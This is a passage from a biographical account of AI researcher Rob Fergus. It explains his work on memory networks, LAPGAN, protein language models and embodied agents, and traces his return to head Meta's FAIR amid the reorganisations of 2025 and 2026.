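Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, one of those students, worked with Fergus, Arthur Szlam and Jason Weston of FAIR on a network that answers questions about a short text. Weston and other colleagues had already built a memory network, which stored the sentences of a story and picked out the relevant ones. Backpropagation needs quantities that change smoothly, and picking a sentence is an all-or-nothing choice, so the designers had to label the sentences that supported each answer in the training data. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced the choice with a weighted average, so that the network could learn from questions and answers alone.

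Each word has a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the program learns. In the simplest version, the list for a sentence is the sum of the lists for its words. Sentence i gets two such lists: m_i, for comparison with the question, and c_i, which holds the information to be passed on. The question becomes a list u. The network then calculates

p_i = exp(u · m_i) / Σ_j exp(u · m_j)

o = Σ_i p_i c_i

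The product u · m_i is a score for how well sentence i matches the question. The first formula, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The second mixes the sentences' information according to those weights. One such lookup is a "hop". The network adds the result to the question and repeats the lookup with the new list:

u_(k+1) = u_k + o_k

After the last hop, K, the model calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, â = softmax(W u_(K+1)), where W is another table of learned numbers. The most probable word is the answer.

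For example, the network might be given the story "John took the milk. John moved to the hallway" and the question "Where is the milk?" Only the first sentence mentions milk, so the first hop might score the two sentences 3 and 0 (these scores are made up), which softmax turns into weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The updated list u_2 then contains information about John as well as the milk. In the second hop, the scores might be 0 and 4, giving weights of 0.02 and 0.98, so the information passed on is mostly about the hallway. Both sentences mention John, but the second hop can favour the later one because each hop can use different embeddings and every sentence's list includes learned numbers for how recent it is. With a single hop, the network would have picked out the sentence about the milk but not the one that gives its location.

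The trained network did much the same on a five-sentence story of this kind. It gave "John took the milk there" a weight of 0.88 in the first hop and 1.00 in the second, then gave all the weight to "John moved to the hallway" in the third.

Sukhbaatar and his colleagues used 20 kinds of computer-generated question, with a vocabulary of only 177 words. The figures are average error rates in per cent, for 1,000 and 10,000 training problems of each kind:

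| Model | Told which sentences matter? | 1,000 problems | 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier memory network | Yes | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Earlier memory network, adapted | No | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| LSTM | No | 51.3 | 36.4 |
| End-to-end network, one hop | No | 25.8 | 24.5 |
| End-to-end network, two hops | No | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| End-to-end network, three hops | No | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| End-to-end network, best version | No | 12.4 | 4.2 |

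The LSTM, the standard network for text at the time, reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so it loses details from a long story. The end-to-end network came fairly close to the earlier memory network with much less help, and most of the improvement came from the second hop. It still did badly on some tasks, such as finding a path between two places, where the best version trained on 1,000 problems got 88% of questions wrong. A larger version with ten times the data reduced that to 2.3%. Results on some tasks varied so much with the random starting values that the researchers trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

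Facebook demonstrated a memory network using short summaries of the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. Given sentences such as "Bilbo took the ring", the network could answer where the ring was at a given point. Popular Science reported Schroepfer's view that this showed an understanding of relationships between objects and time. The published tests used simple, artificial stories, so they support a more modest conclusion.

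The same design also worked as a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. Each memory held one of the preceding words, and a fixed list of numbers replaced the question. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard set of news text, the network scored 111, against 115 for a carefully tuned LSTM. On text from Wikipedia, it scored 147 against the LSTM's 154. The gains were small, but the network made them by drawing on many previous words at once, 200 for the news text and 100 for Wikipedia, without processing them in order.

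Almost all later language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and they work in a similar way. In a transformer's attention step, the list u is called a query, m_i a key and c_i a value. The model compares queries with keys, applies softmax, takes the weighted sum of the values and adds it to the layer's input. The next layer repeats these steps. The main difference is that each word in a transformer has several queries of its own at once, while the memory network has only one. Before memory networks, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had used attention for translation, and Sukhbaatar and his colleagues presented their network as an extension of that work to several lookups per answer.

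### Generating images from coarse to fine

Fergus's early generative models could recognise a motorbike or restore a blurred photograph, but they could not produce a convincing new picture. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, one of his co-authors on adversarial examples, and others introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image h or a generated one and calculates the probability that it is real. Training looks for

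min_G max_D E[log D(h)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for the average over many images. The discriminator's parameters change to make this quantity large, by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator's parameters change to make it small, which means producing images that the discriminator takes for real. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with adversarial examples.

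GANs worked on very small, simple pictures but not on larger ones. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) divided image generation into steps. Soumith Chintala and Szlam were at FAIR, and Remi Denton was Fergus's student at NYU. Their method, LAPGAN, relies on an old way of storing images. A program shrinks a picture I_0 to half its width to get I_1, then enlarges I_1 with an operation u to get a blurred copy of the original. The difference between the original and this copy, h_0 = I_0 − u(I_1), contains the fine detail. Repeating this gives a tiny picture and a stack of detail images, from which the program can rebuild the original exactly.

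LAPGAN generates the details instead of storing them. One network makes an image of 8 by 8 pixels from random numbers. The program enlarges it, and a second network, which receives the blurred enlargement and new random numbers, produces plausible detail to add. In general,

I_k = u(I_(k+1)) + G_k(z_k, u(I_(k+1)))

Three such steps enlarge the image from 8 by 8 pixels to 64 by 64. Each network has its own discriminator, which also receives the blurred image so that it can check whether the detail fits. The researchers trained every level separately, which made it harder for the networks to memorise training pictures. The drawback was that no discriminator evaluated a finished image produced by the whole chain.

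To measure the quality, they showed 15 volunteers real and generated pictures for between a twentieth of a second and two seconds each, and collected about 10,000 judgements. The volunteers mistook LAPGAN's pictures for real ones about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary GAN. The real pictures came from CIFAR-10, the offshoot of Tiny Images, and were so small that even photographs showed little detail.

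The results varied more on larger pictures. On one collection of objects, the images were sharp but lacked clear shapes. The views of bedrooms, towers and churches looked much better, probably because the networks trained on about 10 million photographs. But Denton and colleagues started these views from real photographs shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, so the rough arrangement of light and colour came from the photographs.

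### Language models for proteins

Alexander Rives, another of Fergus's NYU students, applied language modelling to biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines its function. Reading the sequence is cheap, but working out the shape in a laboratory is slow, so known sequences vastly outnumber known structures.

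Rives, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Biological Structure and Function Emerge from Scaling Unsupervised Learning to 250 Million Protein Sequences*, trained a transformer on the sequences alone. The program hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the network predicts them from the rest. If M is the set of hidden positions, training reduces

loss = −Σ_(i in M) log p(x_i | amino acids left visible)

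The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to each amino acid x_i that was really there, so nobody has to label the data. The training data contained 86 billion amino acids in 250 million sequences, according to the 2021 journal version, and the researchers held out a million sequences to check the network's predictions.

Information about structure could help with this task. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once the protein has folded, and if evolution changes one, the other often changes too. A network that picks up such patterns can predict a hidden amino acid from its distant partner. The researchers therefore examined the network's internal activations. A linear projection, which only forms weighted sums of the activations, was enough to recover information about both local folds, such as helices and strands, and the overall shape. This is good evidence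 that the information was already there in an accessible form, because a linear projection is too simple to work out a protein's structure from the raw sequence. The activations also improved existing methods of predicting which amino acids touch, and helped to predict the effects of mutations.

The first version listed Fergus at both NYU and FAIR, Rives only at NYU, and the other six authors at FAIR. The work grew into the ESM family of protein models. By 2026, a review titled *AI foundation models for RNA biology* named ESM-2 and ESM-3 alongside DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 as models that had transformed protein structure prediction.

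### DeepMind New York

DeepMind hired Fergus in June 2020 to lead its New York team. The move became widely known only the following March, when CNBC reported it. DeepMind, based in London, then had around 1,000 employees and competed with FAIR for researchers. DeepMind would not give the size of the New York team, so CNBC estimated from LinkedIn profiles that it had 10 to 15 people. A spokesperson called it "a small core group" that would grow carefully. Its members were working from home because of the pandemic, and Fergus was splitting his time between DeepMind and NYU.

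Little is public about how the team developed after that or how Fergus ran it. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* gives his position at DeepMind as research director. His papers are some evidence of what he worked on there, but ML Anthology doesn't list the authors' employers, so the co-authors are the main clue to which papers he wrote at DeepMind.

The clearest group of papers is about language models guiding embodied agents, which are programs that act through a body, usually in a simulated world. Ishita Dasgupta and Christine Kaeser-Chen, whom CNBC had named as early members of the New York team, co-wrote *Collaborating with Language Models for Embodied Reasoning* (2022) with Fergus. In the system it describes, a language model plans and issues commands, a simple agent carries them out, and a third component reports what happened so that the language model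 can choose the next command. This division makes sense because the simple agent plans poorly but can observe the world and act in it, which the language model cannot do even though it contains a lot of information about the world. Dasgupta and Fergus also co-authored a 2023 paper on using models trained on internet pictures and text to teach embodied agents.

Other papers probably also came out of DeepMind or its parent company, Google. With Manzil Zaheer and others, Fergus worked on finding relevant documents in large collections and on transferring knowledge from a large model to a smaller one. A 2025 paper dealt with training a model on groups of machines that exchange results only occasionally. Fergus returned to image generation with a 2023 paper on combining diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. One of his co-authors was Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose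 early diffusion model Denton and colleagues had compared with LAPGAN in 2015. Diffusion had since replaced GANs as the leading way to generate images.

### Research at NYU from 2020

At the university, Fergus's students at first worked mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Denis Yarats, Ilya Kostrikov and Fergus showed in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2021) that small random shifts of the input images help a program learn to control a simulated body from pictures alone. Although the paper is dated 2021, Yarats and Kostrikov had made the work public before Fergus moved to DeepMind.

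From 2023 he published papers with Ulyana Piterbarg, a doctoral student, and Lerrel Pinto, an NYU roboticist. They began with NetHack, a 1980s dungeon game that is hard for learning programs because it is long, random and unforgiving. In 2024 they trained language models to play it from what had changed on the screen since the last move, instead of the full screen each time. In 2025 they applied a similar idea to programming, training language models to write code as a sequence of edits.

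Fergus also worked with LeCun and Saining Xie, another NYU professor, on *Cambrian-1* (2024), a family of multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text. These models usually combine a language model with a separately trained vision network. The researchers compared many vision networks, because the choice affects what the language model can learn about a picture, and released their models, code and data. A follow-up on video, *Cambrian-S*, appeared at a conference in 2026, with Fei-Fei Li among the authors.

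## Return to Meta as head of FAIR, and his public views

Fergus was still at DeepMind when the top post at FAIR opened. On 1 April 2025 Joelle Pineau, who had directed the laboratory since early 2023, announced that she would leave Meta at the end of May. She had become the public face of Meta's policy of releasing core components of its Llama language models for others to use and modify, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). The South China Morning Post reported that she answered to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer.

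### FAIR in spring 2025

For *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, Goldman (2025) spoke to seven former Meta employees in the week after Pineau's announcement. One of them said the lab was "dying a slow death", and former FAIR researchers agreed. They said Meta had been moving resources from open-ended research to products, and that FAIR got less computing power than the teams working on generative AI. Meta would not comment on how it divided its computing power.

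The history of Llama supports their account. FAIR developed the first Llama model, released in February 2023, and Llama 2, released that July. Within six months of the first Llama paper's publication, more than half of its 14 authors had left Meta, and The Information reported that many of the departures followed an internal fight over computing power. A new product group called GenAI then took over Llama. Meta had moved FAIR into its virtual-reality division in 2022, and in January 2024 it combined FAIR with GenAI. By spring 2025 the laboratory had about 1,000 employees, according to the Financial Times, but it no longer built the company's main models.

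LeCun, who was running FAIR until Meta found a successor, told Goldman that this was "a new beginning". He argued that FAIR could return to its long-term goal now that GenAI was responsible for products. He called that goal advanced machine intelligence (AMI), meaning machines that understand the world, reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as animals and people do. He doubted that large language models would ever achieve this.

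Some people who had left Meta did not think FAIR needed saving. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, called the turn to products a "natural evolution" after a honeymoon period. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team had lost their jobs in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, because companies that want fundamental research should give money to universities. Another former FAIR researcher expected companies to return to exploratory work once they had exploited the current technology.

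Goldman's critics had all left the company, and LeCun was defending a laboratory he had founded, so neither side was neutral. LeCun's argument also depended on Meta leaving FAIR alone to do long-term research, a decision that was no longer his or Pineau's.

### The appointment

On 8 May 2025 Fergus announced on LinkedIn that he was returning to lead FAIR. According to Digital Watch, he thanked Pineau and reaffirmed Meta's long-term commitment to AI. Meta had been looking outside the company for a new head and chose Fergus, who had helped found the laboratory and had worked there for six years. Digital Watch took the choice as a sign that Meta meant to build on its existing research.

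On 27 May, before Pineau's last day, Cox told staff in a memo that he was dividing Meta's AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which would develop Llama. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) FAIR stayed outside the new structure, but its multimedia team moved to AGI Foundations, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported. Nobody lost their job in the reorganisation, and FAIR's independence seemed secure for the time being.

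### Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs

Cox's structure lasted about a month. Llama 4, which GenAI had released in April, had disappointed many researchers, and Zuckerberg began recruiting a new group to build Meta's models. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo, with Wang in charge as Meta's first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025) obtained the memo for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that the division included "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new laboratory for the next generation of models.

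Fergus's laboratory thus became part of a division devoted to superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. Fortune (2025) had pointed out three weeks earlier that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. The new division also limited LeCun's role. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of MSL, while LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR alone.

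On 19 August Wang explained in another memo what he wanted from FAIR. He divided MSL into four teams, which Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, describes as follows:

| Team | Led by | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Wang | Training Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub | Putting models and research into Meta's products |
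| MSL Infrastructure | Aparna Ramini and Amir Frenkel | Data centres and computing hardware |

Fergus kept his post, and he and LeCun would both report to Wang. FAIR was to be an "innovation engine" for MSL, with its research going straight into TBD Lab's training runs. Glover called this a major shift for a laboratory that had worked more like a university department. Wang also led TBD Lab, so he had an obvious interest in research that would help with the next model. Long-term work remained FAIR's official task, but the new arrangement left it less separate from product work than LeCun had counted on in April. Little is public about how much of FAIR's research TBD Lab has used.

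The August plan may have made FAIR slightly larger. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations and divided its staff among the product, infrastructure and FAIR teams. It is unclear whether the multimedia researchers who had left FAIR in May were among those sent to it. Around the same time, Meta stopped all hiring into MSL and transfers from elsewhere in the company, except those Wang personally approved, so Fergus, who had been actively recruiting for FAIR, needed Wang's approval to add researchers.

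### Job cuts and LeCun's departure

According to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, the August reorganisation involved no layoffs. On 22 October, Meta cut about 600 of MSL's several thousand jobs, across FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure. TBD Lab lost no jobs and kept hiring, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Meta's leaders had concluded that the older AI teams were too bureaucratic. Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

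It is unclear how many of the 600 worked at FAIR. If Meta had divided the cuts equally among the three units, FAIR would have lost 200 people, a fifth of the workforce that the Financial Times had counted in spring, but there is no evidence that Meta did so. The choice of teams is better evidence of Meta's priorities than the total. Wang had described FAIR as the source of ideas for TBD Lab, yet he cut FAIR while enlarging TBD Lab. His stated reason, that a smaller laboratory might work faster, could justify the decision. The decision is harder to reconcile with Meta's assurance in April that its commitment to FAIR remained strong.

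On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave and start a company. He confirmed it on LinkedIn later that month. He had spent 12 years at Meta, five as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, and would leave at the end of the year. His start-up, which became AMI Labs, would continue the AMI research he had begun at Meta, with Meta as a partner, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. In the LinkedIn post, LeCun called the creation of FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement.

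LeCun's departure left FAIR without its chief scientist and the main advocate of its research programme, though it did not change whom Fergus reported to. In April LeCun had presented AMI as the laboratory's new purpose, but by the end of the year he was taking it to a separate company. Facebook had brought in two NYU professors, LeCun and Fergus, to build FAIR in 2013, and only Fergus was still at Meta.

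### Releases since his return

FAIR continued to release research models, including V-JEPA 2 and SAM Audio, through these changes.

V-JEPA 2 came out in June 2025 and learns from video, a subject that Fergus had wanted FAIR's vision team to take up ten years earlier. The training program hides large parts of a video clip. An encoder network E turns the visible part, x, into lists of numbers, and a predictor network P uses these to work out what the lists for the hidden parts should be. Training reduces

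‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here m marks the hidden positions, y is the complete clip, and Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly than E. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers at the hidden positions. The slowly changing copy helps prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives every clip the same numbers and the predictor is always right.

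V-JEPA 2 predicts only the encoder's summary of a video, whereas most video generators have to produce every pixel. It can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and focus on predictable ones, such as where a thrown ball will go. This is LeCun's idea of how machines should learn about the world, which he had promoted for years as an alternative to predicting the next word of a text.

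The researchers then used the model to control robot arms. They left the encoder as it was and trained a new predictor, F, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, in which it learned how the arm's movements change the scene. To carry out a task, the program receives a picture of the desired result and searches for the sequence of movements a that minimises

‖F(E(now), a) − E(goal)‖₁

The system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and chooses the one that should bring the scene closest to the goal. It makes the first movement, observes the scene again and makes a new plan. The arms could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere without training on those tasks, as AI Engineer's *FAIR, Meta* describes.

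SAM Audio followed in December 2025. It belongs to the Segment Anything family, which FAIR had started in 2023 with a model that outlines any object a user points to in a photograph. With SAM Audio, a user can isolate a sound, such as a guitar in the recording of a concert, by typing a description, pointing to the guitar in the video or marking a stretch of time in which it plays.

Both projects concern perception and the physical world, which is consistent with TBD Lab building the large language models. FAIR continued to publish its papers, code and models. Glover cites a New York Times report from August 2025 that Wang's group was considering keeping its next large model closed, so the two parts of MSL may have been diverging on openness.

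The Segment Anything models are also used outside the laboratory. Alta Daily, a fashion app, uses them to cut clothes out of photographs of its customers' wardrobes, and had processed more than 20 million images by 2026, according to Meta figures that AI Engineer cites. In July 2026 Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described assistive robotics work at the University of Pittsburgh that uses Segment Anything and DINO, another family of vision models from FAIR.

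These releases do not reliably show Fergus's own preferences. V-JEPA 2 appeared about a month after his appointment, so nearly all the work on it took place under Pineau and LeCun. SAM Audio came seven months into his tenure and is better evidence of what FAIR did under him, but it extended an already well-established line of research.

### His position in 2026

The latest firm evidence that Fergus heads FAIR is from 25 June 2026. Meta had just hired Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo from Virtue AI, which works on the security of AI systems. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta told staff in a memo that Koyejo would report to Fergus as head of FAIR, while Song and Li would report to Friedman.

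Song and Fergus held separate posts, and there is no good reason to call her his successor. The memo that announced her appointment as vice president of AI research still named Fergus as head of FAIR. Four days later, Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, introduced her in much the same terms as the memo. Her title could suggest that she had taken over the laboratory, because Pineau had also been vice president for AI research while running FAIR.

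There is little evidence about Fergus's role at Meta after June. AI Engineer's profile of FAIR, which its editors checked against company sources on 28 August 2026, names him as the leader of the laboratory's longer-term research. However, those sources include Meta's investor call on its third-quarter 2025 results, so the profile may repeat older information. As of early December 2026 there is no known report that he has left, and he most likely still runs FAIR. He also remains a professor at New York University, according to NYU's *Tenure-Track Faculty*.

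### Public statements on research and risk

Fergus has made few public statements about where AI should go. The main one on FAIR's direction is the LinkedIn post of May 2025, which, according to Digital Watch, was mostly about Meta's commitment to AI. Digital Watch also wrote that Fergus aimed to move FAIR toward "human-level" experiences with technology. Meta had used almost the same words in April when it described the purpose of FAIR's research to Goldman. A new head of FAIR would likely repeat the company's goal, so the phrase is little evidence of how he thinks researchers should reach it, or how soon they might.

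Press coverage of FAIR in 2025 mostly quoted LeCun, whose opinions are not a reliable guide to Fergus's. The two have worked together since NYU, but their research does not suggest that they agree about everything. While LeCun was arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, Fergus was publishing papers that used them for planning, games and programming. Those papers show that he found language models useful. Many people who do also think that something else will eventually be needed, so the papers don't establish whether he agrees with LeCun on this point.

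It is similarly hard to establish whether he thinks the most capable models should be open. He has practised open research throughout his career, helping to release datasets and models from Caltech 101 to Cambrian-1. Meta's own position on opening its most capable models seemed to be changing in 2025.

The clearest document on the harm AI can do with Fergus's name on it is the June 2020 letter withdrawing the Tiny Images dataset. The letter deals only with that dataset, and neither it nor the 2013 paper on adversarial examples contains an argument about the dangers of more capable systems.

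Researchers have also stated their views on AI risk in open letters. In the best-known early one, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2015, the signatories called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" both important and timely. More than 8,000 people have signed it. It is unclear whether Fergus signed it or any of the later letters with stronger warnings. A signature on the 2015 letter would reveal little about his views, because researchers who disagreed sharply about the danger could all accept its wording.
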